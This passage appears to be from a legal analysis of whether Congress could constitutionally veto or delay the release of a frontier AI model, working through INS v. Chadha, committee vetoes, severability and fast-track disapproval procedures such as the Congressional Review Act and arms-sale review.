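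Requiring both chambers to disapprove a release would still leave the President no chance to reject the veto. In *Process Gas Consumers Group v. Consumer Energy Council of America* (1983), a short order issued soon after Chadha's victory, the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the gas ruling without hearing argument. The same order affirmed a decision against a two-chamber veto over Federal Trade Commission rules, which also bypassed the President. If the House and Senate both disapproved Model M, their resolution would be just as ineffective until they presented it to the President. It would then be a joint resolution, which is ordinary lawmaking.

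A weaker veto might only postpone the release. One of the statutes listed in White's dissent gave either chamber this kind of power, letting it delay certain farm-credit regulations. But if the House could hold back Model M for an extra 60 days, the developer would lose its right to release the model during that time, so the veto would still fail Burger's test. Acting alone, the House could safely pass only a resolution with no legal effect. It could declare Model M too dangerous and urge the developer to wait, but the developer would be free to release it anyway.

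### When a chamber judges one company

Powell would have decided Chadha's case without ruling on legislative vetoes in general. He thought the House had acted as a court, because it had decided that six particular people failed to meet criteria in an existing statute rather than making a general rule. Chadha had no lawyer and no hearing before the House. Powell compared the result to a person being acquitted of a crime and then found guilty by one chamber of Congress.

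Powell traced his concern to the state legislatures of the 1780s, which had decided individual disputes that belonged in court. The framers responded by separating the branches and banning bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial. Powell believed that voters could hold Congress to account most effectively when it made rules for everyone. He warned that when Congress decides one person's case, that person is exposed to "the tyranny of a shifting majority".

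Burger's majority rejected the view that the House had acted as a court, because courts decide disputes between parties and nobody could have appealed the Attorney General's decision to let Chadha stay. Powell replied that this missed the point, because the House had still taken over a job that the law generally gives to an impartial tribunal.

A vote on Model M would raise the same problem. Members would have to judge facts about one company's product, such as whether tests showed that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. They could do so without hearing from the developer's engineers, perhaps after a competitor had lobbied them. Nothing would require the House to treat two equally dangerous models alike. Adding criteria to the clause would give members some guidance but would also make the vote look more like a judgment on whether one company had met a legal standard.

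Powell's reasoning is narrower than Burger's. If the U.S. Supreme Court ever retreated to it, a veto over general safety rules might survive, but one aimed at a single company's model would not. A veto that cancelled an agency's block would be somewhat easier to defend on Powell's view, because he saw less risk of oppression when Congress gives someone a benefit, at least when it is spending public money, than when it takes away a right. But releasing a dangerous model could still harm other people, who would also have had no hearing.

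### White's defence of the veto

White accused the majority of destroying a valuable tool for controlling the executive. By his count, the legislative veto appeared in nearly 200 statutes. Presidents had often accepted it in exchange for broad new powers. Under government reorganisation laws, for example, they sent Congress 115 plans, and Congress vetoed 23. Without the veto, White argued, Congress would have to write impossibly detailed laws or hand power to agencies without a dependable way to check it.

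That choice is especially awkward for AI, because Congress cannot list every dangerous capability in advance, and a general instruction leaves much to the agency's judgment. White also doubted that Congress could rely on passing a corrective law afterwards, because an agency's mistake might already have done damage. This could happen if the agency let a developer publish a dangerous model's weights.

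White's main legal argument was that a statute delegating power to an agency should also be able to reserve a check for Congress. Agencies write regulations that have the force of law, although neither chamber votes on them and the President does not sign them. The courts allow this because an earlier statute authorised it. The U.S. Supreme Court had even upheld laws that let farmers vote down restrictions on selling their crops, so after the ruling for Chadha, it seemed that Congress could give farmers a veto that it could not keep for itself.

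White also thought the one-chamber veto satisfied the purpose of bicameralism and presentment. Chadha was already deportable, and he could stay permanently only if the Attorney General suspended his deportation and neither chamber objected. The House, the Senate and the executive could therefore each prevent a change in his status, just as they could if Congress were considering a bill to let him stay.

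Whether this argument can help an AI veto depends on the default rule. If a statute banned frontier releases unless the Commerce Department cleared the model and neither chamber objected, every release would need the agreement of the department, the House and the Senate. White would probably have upheld that arrangement. Under the drafted clause, however, Model M may be released unless one chamber objects, so the House alone can change the developer's legal position. Its sponsors could redescribe the clause as a ban that lifts after 30 days without an objection, but nobody in the executive branch would have agreed to lift the ban, so the clause would probably fail even on White's reasoning.

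Burger wrote that Article I guarantees an opportunity for deliberation and debate, and that Congress cannot turn an executive proposal into law by staying silent. White pointed out that the Court had itself relied on congressional silence that same year, when it took Congress's failure to overturn a tax ruling as a sign of approval.

Wilkey had already answered the delegation argument in the gas case. He reasoned that Congress may give an agency more power if it expects to be able to veto the agency's decisions, so a veto meant to restrain an agency could increase the government's total power over private companies. And if Congress has given away too much power, it can take it back by statute. That remedy is weaker under divided government, because the President can veto a bill that withdraws power from his own Commerce Secretary.

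White's argument about the courts was stronger. Burger had relied on judges to keep the Attorney General within the statute, but he acknowledged that he knew of no case in which a court had reviewed a decision to suspend a deportation. Nobody had a right to appeal one. An AI law could leave the same gap. If the Commerce Department wrongly cleared a dangerous model, the developer would not challenge the decision, and other people might struggle to show the injury needed to sue before the model harmed anyone.

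Some scholars still defended parts of the legislative veto after 1983. Peter Strauss, in *Was There a Baby in the Bathwater?* (1983), argued that the Court should have distinguished vetoes over regulation from vetoes used in direct political dealings between Congress and the President, such as those over government reorganisation. That distinction offers little support for a veto over AI releases, which would regulate private companies. William Eskridge and John Ferejohn made a broader defence in *The Article I, Section 7 Game* (1992), arguing that broad delegation shifts power towards the executive, because the President can veto any bill reversing an agency's policy, and that a legislative veto can restore some of the balance. Their argument explains why a House majority might want the power, but it would not allow a lower court to disregard *Chadha*.

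Supporters also often defend the veto as faster than legislation. Senator Jacob Javits pointed out that Congress could pass a simple resolution, with no amendments allowed, much faster than an ordinary bill. Wilkey agreed that this might be true, but replied that the chambers' own rules caused much of the delay. The chambers could adopt a fast procedure for disapproving an agency's action, provided that both voted and the President received the result.

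### If Congress can ban a release, can it attach a veto?

The best argument for treating AI releases differently starts from Congress's power to regulate them. If Congress could ban the release of all frontier models, leaving aside any free-speech objection, it might also seem able to take the milder step of allowing releases unless either chamber objects. Developers would have little reason to complain about that condition, because Congress could have banned their releases altogether.

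Congress's power to regulate AI companies would not justify a one-chamber veto over model releases, because even its exceptionally broad power over immigration did not justify one in *INS v. Chadha*. Chadha had no right to remain in the country after his visa expired, and the Attorney General could have refused to let him stay even if he met every statutory condition. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that Congress had full authority over immigration, but said this did not settle whether Congress had used a permissible method to exercise it.

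Wilkey explained that if calling the veto a "condition" made it valid, Congress could make every right and duty in every statute conditional on neither chamber voting to end it. The House could then repeal the tax code, or any other law written this way, by a simple resolution, bypassing the whole lawmaking procedure.

The President's signature on the original statute would not solve the problem. Burger noted that Presidents often sign bills containing parts they think are unconstitutional, and that a court can still strike those parts down. A President who approved a review system for AI models in 2027 would not have approved each later decision under it. Congress also could not create an exception to Article I by statute, because only an amendment can change the Constitution.

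Congress can attach other conditions to a release. It could permit a release only after the developer completed a test, or only if an official found that the model met a safety standard. Those conditions depend on facts or on an official's application of the law. A one-chamber veto would instead let the House or the Senate alone make a new policy decision each time a developer gave notice.

### What would survive without the veto

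When a court strikes down part of a statute, it must decide whether the rest can stand, a question called severability. The answer could matter more to a developer than the ruling on the veto itself, because the surviving provisions might block the model's release, allow it, or leave the decision to an agency that Congress never intended to act unsupervised.

| Design | If only the veto falls | If the power linked to the veto falls too |
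|---|---|---|
| Developer gives notice; either chamber may disapprove | Developer waits out the notice period, then may release | Developer may release without notice or delay |
| Agency must clear the model; either chamber may veto the clearance | Agency's clearance is final | Ban remains, but the agency can no longer lift it |
| Agency may block the model; either chamber may cancel the block | Agency's block stands | Agency cannot block the model |

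Under the second design, a developer could win its constitutional argument and still be unable to release its model. This would happen if a judge struck down both the veto and the agency's power to clear models but left the underlying ban in place. Congress's lawyers sought a similar result against Chadha, arguing that if the veto fell, the Attorney General's power to suspend deportations had to fall too, and the government would have to deport him anyway.

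The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument largely because the immigration statute had a severability clause, under which the rest of the Act would stand if any provision was invalid. Burger read the clause as creating a presumption that Congress wanted to keep the Attorney General's power. The law's history supported him, because Congress had once handled hardship cases through separate bills for individual immigrants and had found the work intolerable. In one session the House spent five and a half hours on four such bills without finishing any of them.

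Rehnquist drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. Congress had changed the form of its control several times, but for 40 years it had refused to give the Attorney General the final say. In his view, removing the veto left a law that Congress had never been willing to pass. White agreed, and read the severability clause as separating the major parts of the Act, not the provisions within a single section.

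The gas statute had no severability clause, so Wilkey asked whether Congress would have passed the rest of the section without the veto. He decided that it would have, because neither chamber's original bill had included a veto and members mentioned it only twice during days of debate on the final version. White disagreed when the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court. He believed the veto had been central to the compromise, because it let Congress try the new pricing system on a small group of companies without committing to expand it.

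In Alaska Airlines v. Brock (1987), the Supreme Court returned to the question of whether the rest of a law survives when its legislative veto is invalid. Congress had created protections for airline workers who lost their jobs after deregulation, and had let either chamber veto the Labor Secretary's regulations under the programme. The airlines argued that the invalid veto made the whole programme invalid. The justices unanimously disagreed. They asked whether the law would still work as Congress had intended without the veto, and found that the duty to hire displaced workers did not depend on it.

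But the justices also recognised that Congress might sometimes grant a very broad or controversial power only because it could veto the results. A power to stop frontier AI releases could fit that description. Suppose several Republicans voted for the third design in the table only because the House could cancel the Commerce Secretary's orders. Without the veto, the Secretary would have the unchecked power those members had refused to support. A developer would then have a serious argument that courts should strike down the blocking power too, particularly if the debates in Congress showed that those votes had depended on the veto.

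Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by stating in the statute what happens if a court strikes down the veto. An ordinary severability clause would help preserve the agency's power, though a judge could still conclude from other evidence that Congress would not have wanted the agency to have that power without the veto. A clause that named the veto would leave less room for White's objection. Members who distrusted the agency could instead provide that its power to block models ends if the veto is invalid.

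They could also write a fallback. For the second design, it might read:

> If a court holds the disapproval provision invalid, each clearance shall take effect 30 days after the Department reports it to Congress.

Under this fallback, the Department would keep its power to clear models, and the developer would know how long it had to wait. Congress would have 30 days to pass a law stopping the release. Burger compared what remained of the immigration statute to a delay of this kind, which the U.S. Supreme Court had approved in 1941. The 30 days would have to run automatically after every clearance, because if the House could start or extend the delay by its own resolution, the fallback would contain another one-chamber veto.

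## Vetoes by committees and by boards with legislators on them

Congress could also try giving the veto to a smaller group than a whole chamber. A committee can meet at short notice, and its members and staff may know more about AI than most of their colleagues do. A drafter might write:

> No developer may release a covered model until the House Committee on Energy and Commerce approves the release.

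The clause would let the committee's chair keep Model M off the market alone by never scheduling a vote. It fails the test in *INS v. Chadha* because the committee's approval would make an illegal release legal without a vote of either full chamber and without the President's signature. Requiring a joint committee's approval would fail for the same reason, as would giving a committee the power to disapprove releases.

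Government lawyers had objected to committee vetoes long before 1983. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Controls of Agency Decisions* (2005), Acting Attorney General William Rogers complained in 1957 that such vetoes let "mere handfuls of members" speak for Congress. In 1982 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a committee veto over reorganisations of the housing department.

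Congress has kept writing legislative vetoes despite *INS v. Chadha*. Louis Fisher, a separation-of-powers specialist at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), counted more than 400 new ones in the two decades after the decision. Most were committee vetoes, according to CRS's *Legislative Vetoes After Chadha*. A later survey found nearly 1,000 by the end of 2013, but CRS's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) cautions that this figure seems to include clauses that Congress re-enacts every year. One spending law for 2026 requires both Appropriations Committees to approve certain charges for a working capital fund before officials can levy them.

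### Why agencies obey vetoes that courts would not enforce

Presidents usually sign these spending bills and object afterwards in a signing statement, which explains how they interpret the new law. Lyndon Johnson wrote in 1963 that he would treat one committee's veto as a request for information. In 1978 Jimmy Carter announced that his administration would treat legislative vetoes as report-and-wait provisions, meaning it would notify Congress, wait for the required period, and then go ahead even if a committee objected.

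Agencies often still do what the committee wants because they need its goodwill for next year's budget. Congress had, for example, set spending ceilings on NASA's programmes, which the agency could exceed with permission from the Appropriations Committees. In 1984, Ronald Reagan's signing statement implied that NASA no longer needed their permission. The House Appropriations Committee replied that it would repeal both the veto and NASA's authority to exceed the ceilings, so that the agency would need a new Act of Congress every time a project ran over budget.

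NASA's administrator, James Beggs, proposed to the committees that Congress move the ceilings out of the statute and into the conference report, which explains a bill but is not itself law. In return, NASA would promise not to exceed them without the committees' approval. The committees kept their veto without a statutory clause that a court could strike down.

The foreign aid agency had a similar fight in 1987, after the White House budget office said that a committee veto over the agency's transfers of money was unconstitutional. David Obey, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of the agency's budget, reportedly answered, "so the hell with it, spend the money like we appropriated it". When the budget office objected again a year later, Congress deleted both the veto and the power to transfer money. In 1989 the two sides agreed that the agency could transfer money after notifying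 the committees and waiting 15 days.

Some agencies have written a requirement for committee approval into their own manuals. The Transportation Department's 2005 guidance told staff not to shift certain funds until both appropriations subcommittees had approved. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dead Letter, Live Practice* argues that committee vetoes of this kind still work, regardless of what presidents write in signing statements.

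At least one court has approved this deference. The government's property agency had adopted a regulation to sell surplus property after 35 days if the committees made no adverse comment. A trial court called this an unconstitutional veto, but a federal appeals court reversed in *City of Alexandria v. United States* (1984) because the agency had chosen to bind itself.

A committee would find it much harder to strike such a bargain over AI releases. Fisher noted in 2005 that nobody had litigated the surviving committee vetoes and nobody seemed likely to have standing to do so. NASA was not going to sue the committee that funded it. The developer of Model M would lose sales from the first day of a block, so it would have a reason to sue and an injury to show a judge. It also doesn't depend on the committee for money. The committee could threaten it with a new law, but Trump might veto that.

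An informal veto is more plausible where an agency already controls the release. Suppose Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and the Commerce Secretary promised the House Energy and Commerce Committee in a letter never to end an emergency order without its consent. *INS v. Chadha* does not forbid a voluntary promise. But the Act would let the Secretary renew an order only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary kept the order in force to please the committee after the evidence no longer supported that finding, the developer could ask a court to set the order aside.

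The 2026 Congressional Research Service report suggests that Congress may also pass some vetoes that courts won't enforce in order to set up a challenge to *Chadha* itself. Postell (2026) argues that the Supreme Court should overrule the decision if it won't put stricter limits on how much power Congress can delegate. Until the Court overrules *Chadha*, courts would be unlikely to enforce a committee veto over Model M.

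### Officials and boards that Congress controls

Congress could instead set up an expert body outside its committees and keep some control over who runs it. The Supreme Court considered such control in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). A 1985 deficit law had required the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to determine budget cuts that the President then had to carry out. As the 2026 Congressional Research Service report explains, the Court treated the Comptroller General as an officer of Congress because Congress could remove him. Relying partly on *Chadha*, it held that such an officer cannot execute the law.

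The law's defenders argued the Comptroller General's job was mechanical. The Court disagreed, because he had to judge facts and interpret the statute. The same reasoning would be a serious problem for an AI testing office whose director Congress could remove. Even if the statute banned every model that failed the office's tests, the director would have to choose the tests and decide what counted as a failure, which takes at least as much judgment as estimating a deficit.

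In 1986, Congress transferred the management of Washington's two federal airports to a regional authority and created a Board of Review of nine members of Congress who could veto the authority's decisions. The statute described them as serving "in their individual capacities", as representatives of the airports' users. After the board allowed a plan for improvements at National Airport, local people who feared more noise and pollution sued. In *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the board violated the separation of powers, even though it had not vetoed the plan.

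An AI release board made up of senators and representatives would also be unconstitutional, even if the statute called them representatives of AI users. If deciding whether to release Model M counts as executing the law, then under *Bowsher* Congress's agents cannot take part, and if it counts as making law, the decision must pass both chambers and go to the President. The Constitution also bars members of Congress from holding another federal office at the same time, an objection the Court did not have to resolve in the airports case.

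The airports statute also provided that if a court stopped the Board of Review from acting, the airports authority would lose the power to make any decision that it had to submit to the board. If an AI law included a similar clause and required the board's approval before each release, striking down the board would leave nobody able to clear a model, and every frontier release would stop until Congress passed a new law.

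Sponsors might then leave the votes to officials appointed by the President and let legislators attend without voting. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, once worked this way. The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House sat with its six voting members but had no vote. When the commission sued the National Rifle Association's political fund, the fund challenged the commission's membership. In *Federal Election Com'n v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that Congress could not place its agents on the commission, and that the commission therefore had no authority to bring the case.

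The commission had argued that the two officials only informed and advised it. According to the FEC's own summary, the court replied that advice implies influence and that the officials' "mere presence" could affect the other members. The Supreme Court dismissed the commission's appeal in 1994 without deciding whether the lower court was right, so the ruling still carries most weight in Washington, where the FRONTIER Act would send challenges to emergency orders. One non-voting senator on an AI board could be enough to void its order against Model M, and the developer would not have to prove that the senator had influenced anyone.

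Congress could easily avoid this problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Court Rules FEC Invalid Because 2 Members Are Tied to Congress* reported that the judges suggested amending the election law to remove the two officials. The sponsors of an AI board could require it to send reports to legislators instead of giving them seats.

### An office that only advises

A congressional office could lawfully test models and publish what it found. The Commerce Secretary could rely on its report when deciding whether to suspend Model M, as long as the Secretary remained free to disagree. Legal problems arise if the office's advice can delay a release.

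After Congress lost the airports case, it replaced the Board of Review's veto in 1991 with a power to make recommendations. Board members no longer had to be members of Congress, but eight of the nine were, and congressional leaders supplied the lists of candidates. If the airports authority rejected a recommendation, it had to report to Congress and wait 60 legislative days before acting, which could last six months.

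The federal appeals court in Washington struck down this version in *Hechinger v. Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority* (1994). It found that the board was still acting for Congress and that the board's objections had legal effect because they delayed the authority's plans. Congress abolished the board two years later.

Courts have been more tolerant of delays in government contracting. A company that loses a federal contract can protest to the Comptroller General, and the agency must usually suspend the award or the work while he considers the complaint. His recommendation does not bind the agency. Two other federal appeals courts upheld this arrangement in the 1980s, in *Ameron v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* and *Lear Siegler v. Lehman*. They stressed that the pause could last only as long as the protest required, and that the agency could go ahead sooner if it had a compelling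 reason. In *Hechinger*, by contrast, the board chose when to trigger a delay, and the airports authority could not override it.

A cautious drafter could follow the contracting law by delaying every frontier release by the same 45 days, giving the testing office access to the model during that time, and letting the Commerce Secretary end the wait early. The office could then study Model M without deciding how long the developer had to wait. If the director could choose which models to hold back, or add another month after a worrying result, the office would look much more like the board in *Hechinger*. The Supreme Court has never decided how much discretion a congressional body may have over such a delay.

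### The proposed AI committees of 2026

Members of Congress spent the autumn of 2026 debating whether AI should have its own committee. AI already falls under many committees. The sponsors of the June discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act split it into 11 bills. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

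Senator Ruben Gallego asked Senate leaders on 9 September for a bipartisan select committee, a panel set up for a particular subject, and Senator Ben Ray Luján made a similar request on 24 September. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reported that Luján's committee would hold hearings, coordinate the Senate's work on AI and recommend policy. His letter did not specify who would sit on the committee or detail its jurisdiction. Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee of both chambers. The Center for American Progress did too, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, and its chief worry is AI systems that automate AI research.

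The idea has also had Republican support. FedScoop's *California Republican looks to codify NAIRR, establish select committee on AI* reported that Obernolte, in an earlier interview, listed a House select committee among his priorities. According to Lau and colleagues, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a House panel, but by November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Van Hollen lost the Senate Democratic leadership election on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position on the joint committee.

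Reports of these proposals mention no veto over releases. Congress can create a committee without Trump's signature because that is an internal matter, but for the same reason the resolution creating the committee cannot change a developer's legal rights.

A separate statute could give the committee prior review by requiring every developer to notify it and then wait 45 days. This would probably be lawful, because the wait would not depend on a vote. Letting the committee extend the wait would raise the objection from *Hechinger*. Even letting it shorten the wait would be risky, because a committee that waived the last 30 days for one developer would be lifting a legal restriction by itself.

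### What a committee could do about Model M

If a developer gave notice on 1 March 2027 of a release planned for 15 April, a committee would have time to investigate. It could ask the developer for its test results that week and hold a hearing in March. Congress was already doing some of this in 2026. After the breach of Hugging Face, Senator Hawley told OpenAI's chief executive that his subcommittee was investigating the company, and Senator Blumenthal wrote to ask for information, according to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

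If the developer refused to hand over its results, a committee with subpoena power could order it to. The judges in *Lear Siegler* warned against reading Burger's test literally. Read that way, it might forbid subpoenas, because they change the legal duties of people outside Congress, yet nobody thinks a subpoena needs the President's signature. The developer might still resist, and it could release Model M before anyone forced it to comply.

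The committee could publish its findings, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. A credible report that Model M helped testers plan a biological attack might drive away customers or lead the Commerce Secretary to use any emergency power the law provided. The developer might also postpone the release voluntarily.

Congress can also use its control over spending, though this gives it less power over a private developer than over NASA. It could pass a law barring federal agencies from buying Model M. A committee can lawfully veto some government spending if the rules of Congress forbid an appropriation until the committee approves the project. Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon accepted this arrangement for public buildings because it governed only how Congress handled its own bills. The same arrangement could give an AI committee control over money for a federal testing laboratory,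 but a developer that funded Model M privately could still release it on 15 April.

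## Blocking or approving a release by Act of Congress

Congress could stop the release of Model M itself by passing a law against it before 15 April. But an ordinary bill can sit in committee for months, and 41 senators can prevent a final vote. A statute passed in advance could reduce both problems by making every developer wait while Congress decides and by guaranteeing a quick vote. It might read:

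> A developer may not release a covered model until 45 days after it notifies Congress, and may not release the model after that if Congress has enacted a joint resolution prohibiting the release.

Under this clause, neither chamber could change the developer's rights by itself. A statute passed by both chambers and signed by the President would impose the 45-day wait, and any ban on Model M would require a second law made the same way.

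The Supreme Court accepted a similar waiting period in *Sibbach v. Wilson & Co.* (1941). Sibbach sued over an injury and refused a medical examination, which the new federal rules of civil procedure allowed a judge to order. The Supreme Court had written those rules under a 1934 statute that delayed them until the Attorney General had reported them to Congress and the session had ended. Congress let them stand. The majority saw the delay as a familiar way for Congress to review how others used the power it had given them. In *INS v. Chadha*, Burger distinguished the delay from the House's veto because the 1934 statute only gave Congress time to legislate.

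### How a fast-track resolution would move

The usual model for the drafted clause is the Arms Export Control Act, which governs American weapons sales abroad. The President must notify Congress 30 days before completing a large sale, or 15 days if the buyer is a NATO member or one of five other allies. Congress can prohibit the sale by joint resolution.

The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) describes the Senate's procedure for resolutions disapproving arms sales. After a senator introduces a resolution, the Foreign Relations Committee has ten calendar days to report it. If it misses that deadline, a supporter can move to discharge the resolution, which means taking it from the committee to the full Senate. Senators can debate the discharge motion for only one hour and the resolution for ten hours, and they cannot amend the resolution. A simple majority can therefore pass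 it, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Bernie Sanders moved to discharge a resolution against a sale to Israel on 15 April 2026, according to the Congressional Record's *Providing for Congressional Disapproval of the Proposed Foreign Military Sale* (2026).

The House procedure is weaker. A resolution gets priority only after the Foreign Affairs Committee has reported it, and the Act provides no way to force the committee to do so. If Congress copied this procedure in an AI statute, a committee chair could block a resolution against Model M by ignoring it, and the release would go ahead. That would be constitutional, because the chair would only be preventing a new law.

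Suppose a senator introduces a resolution against Model M on 2 March 2027. After the committee does nothing for ten days, the Senate discharges it and passes the resolution on 17 March. The House passes the resolution on 23 March, and Congress presents it to Trump the next day. He has ten days, not counting Sundays, so he can wait until 5 April to veto it. Congress then has nine days before the release date to attempt an override. Even this schedule assumes that members work through Easter, which falls on 28 March. Under the arms law, a recess does not stop the clock.

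A 30-day wait would end on 31 March, before Trump had decided whether to sign the resolution, so the developer could release the model in the meantime. If Congress later overrode a veto, it could still end paid access to the model, but it could not recall published weights.

Congress might therefore want to pause the waiting period once both chambers had voted. The Congressional Review Act, a 1996 statute for overturning agency regulations, similarly keeps a major regulation on hold if the President vetoes a resolution against it, until a chamber fails to override the veto or 30 session days pass. But the developer of Model M could argue that Congress was prolonging its wait through votes that had not yet become law, much as it had blocked the trade commission's rules through votes that bypassed the President. A fixed wait of 60 or 75 days would avoid that argument, but it would delay every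 safe model.

### What happened when Congress used these procedures

Three statutes give Congress a special procedure for passing a joint resolution against an executive branch decision. Through 2024, Presidents vetoed 24 of these resolutions, and Congress overrode none of the vetoes.

| Statute | Decisions covered | Resolutions that became law | Resolutions vetoed | Vetoes overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
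| Arms Export Control Act | Weapons sales and related exports | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| National Emergencies Act | Declarations of national emergency | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Congressional Review Act | Agency regulations | 20 | 17 | 0 |

The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2024) counts 298 resolutions that members of Congress introduced against arms exports between 1974 and 2024. Of these, 171 were concurrent resolutions, which both chambers must pass but which do not go to the President. Congress replaced that procedure with the joint resolution in 1986, after *INS v. Chadha*. The only resolution to become law, in 1985, led Ronald Reagan to postpone a sale to Jordan but did not block it permanently.

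In May 1986, the Senate voted 73 to 22 against a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia, and the House voted 356 to 62 for a similar resolution. Reagan vetoed the resolution that reached him but promised to leave out the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles, the most controversial part of the sale. The Senate then voted 66 to 34 to override the veto, one vote short of the required two-thirds. An override on a fighter-aircraft project with Japan failed by the same margin in 1989. When Trump vetoed three resolutions against exports to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in 2019, no override attempt got more than 46 votes.

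The 1986 vote shows why a large majority against Model M might not be enough to override a veto. After a President vetoes a resolution, members of his party have a new reason to support him, and a concession can persuade others that they have already won. The developer of Model M could offer a concession, such as selling access to the model but keeping its weights private.

Congress has had more influence over arms sales before the formal notice arrives than after. Since 1976, the executive branch has given committees confidential warning of major sales, and the State Department usually delays the formal notice if a member objects. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes this informal process as more important than the formal vote. But it depends on cooperation, and in February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion of arms sales to Israel despite a committee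 hold. An AI developer could similarly brief the committees before giving notice and fix any problem they found, but it could also ignore them.

Another weakness of the arms law, which an AI statute could avoid, is that a President who declares an emergency can complete a sale without waiting. Mike Pompeo, Trump's Secretary of State, used this exception for 22 transfers in 2019, and Marco Rubio used it in March 2026 for sales to Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Jordan and Kuwait. If an AI law contained the same exception, Trump could let the developer release Model M on 2 March, the day after it gave notice. A narrower exception might allow only limited access for defending computer networks during an attack.

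A chamber can also disable its own fast track, as the House did under the National Emergencies Act. The Act gives a committee 15 calendar days to report a resolution ending an emergency. Trump vetoed two such resolutions in 2019, both aimed at the emergency he had declared to build a border wall, and Joe Biden signed one in 2023 ending the COVID-19 emergency. In March 2025, House Republicans wanted to avoid a vote on ending the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico. The House adopted a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days for a resolution ending that emergency. The Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules, so a House majority that wanted to protect an AI developer could do the same.

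The Congressional Review Act has the best record, but mostly because of changes of President. Congress used it to overturn 20 regulations up to 2024: one in 2001, 16 in 2017 and 2018, and three in 2021. Nearly all came from an administration of the other party that had just left office, so the new President was glad to sign the resolutions overturning them. Trump signed at least 16 more in 2025.

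A resolution of disapproval usually fails when the sitting President supports the regulation. Ballotpedia's *Joe Biden* lists his 13 vetoes, 11 of which protected regulations from such resolutions. One of those resolutions, on accounting for cryptocurrency, had passed the Senate by 60 votes to 38. If Trump's own Commerce Department cleared Model M in March 2027, a veto would probably defeat a resolution against the clearance.

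### The votes needed to override Trump

If everyone votes, the Democrats would have to win over up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to reach the 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes needed. The Senate is the harder chamber because they would need a quarter of its Republicans, compared with about 18 per cent of those in the House.

Absences would slightly lower the number of votes needed to override a veto, because only members who vote count towards the two thirds. If 15 representatives and three senators were absent, an override would take 280 votes in the House and 65 in the Senate. If every senator voted, 34 could sustain Trump's veto even if every other member of Congress wanted to stop the release.

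Once the fast track existed, 51 senators could send a resolution to the President. But creating it would require a statute, which would need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate and then either Trump's signature or a veto override.

### Why existing law would not cover Model M

The Congressional Review Act is already in force, so the new Democratic majorities could try to use it against Model M without passing a new AI statute. But the Act covers only rules, and it excludes any "rule of particular applicability", meaning one that applies to a named company or a specific case rather than a whole class.

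A Commerce Department decision to clear Model M would fall outside the Act. The clearance would probably be a licence, which counts as an order, not a rule. Even if a court called it a rule, the exclusion would cover it because it would apply to one developer's product. If no law required clearance, there might be no agency decision for Congress to disapprove.

Congress could, however, disapprove a general AI regulation, such as one raising the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold, because it would apply to every developer. If the department raised the threshold far enough to exempt Model M, a successful resolution would bring the model back under the Act. The resolution would not block the release by itself, but the Commerce Secretary could then use the emergency power.

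Disapproval can also make a model easier to release. If Congress overturned a regulation requiring safety tests, developers would no longer have to run them. The agency could not reissue the regulation in "substantially the same" form unless Congress passed a new law allowing it, so a vote meant to remove one badly designed test could make it harder to introduce a better one.

### California's emission waivers

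In 2025, Congress used the Congressional Review Act on decisions that its own advisers said were not rules. The Clean Air Act lets California set stricter vehicle-emission standards than the federal government if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants a waiver. Under Biden, the EPA had granted waivers for California's electric-car programme and two programmes for trucks and heavy engines. After Trump returned to office, it sent the three waivers to Congress as if they were rules.

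The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, concluded in March 2025 that the waivers were orders, not rules, and that even if they were rules, they would be rules of particular applicability. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, also found that the resolutions did not qualify for the fast track. On 21 May the Senate voted to treat the resolutions as eligible anyway, which let Republicans avoid a filibuster. The next day the resolution against the electric-car waiver passed 51 to 44. Trump signed all three resolutions on 12 June.

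California and ten other states sued the same day. They argued that the government had mislabelled the waivers to get around the Senate's normal procedure and had intruded on the states' authority. The government relied partly on a clause in the Congressional Review Act that bars courts from reviewing actions taken under the Act. Its more basic answer was that both chambers had passed the resolutions and the President had signed them.

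That second answer is hard to rebut. Even if the waivers were outside the Congressional Review Act, Congress could have revoked them by an ordinary law, and a joint resolution becomes one once the President signs it. Since *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark* (1892), courts have generally refused to examine whether Congress followed the right steps in passing an officially signed bill. They are also reluctant to enforce one chamber's debating rules against its own majority.

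A Senate majority could cite this episode as a precedent for using the fast track against the clearance of Model M. But in 2025 the EPA submitted the waivers because the new administration wanted Congress to cancel them. Trump's Commerce Department would have no such reason to submit its own decision on Model M. Even if the Senate found a way to proceed without that submission, the California precedent would only help the resolution avoid a filibuster. The President could still veto it, and in this case he probably would.

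### The AI OVERWATCH Act

In 2026, Congress came closest to reviewing individual decisions about AI with a bill on computer chips. The U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), which Representative Brian Mast introduced in December 2025, would apply the arms-sale procedure to exports of advanced chips. It could limit the computing power that Chinese developers use to train models, but it would not let Congress block a model's release.

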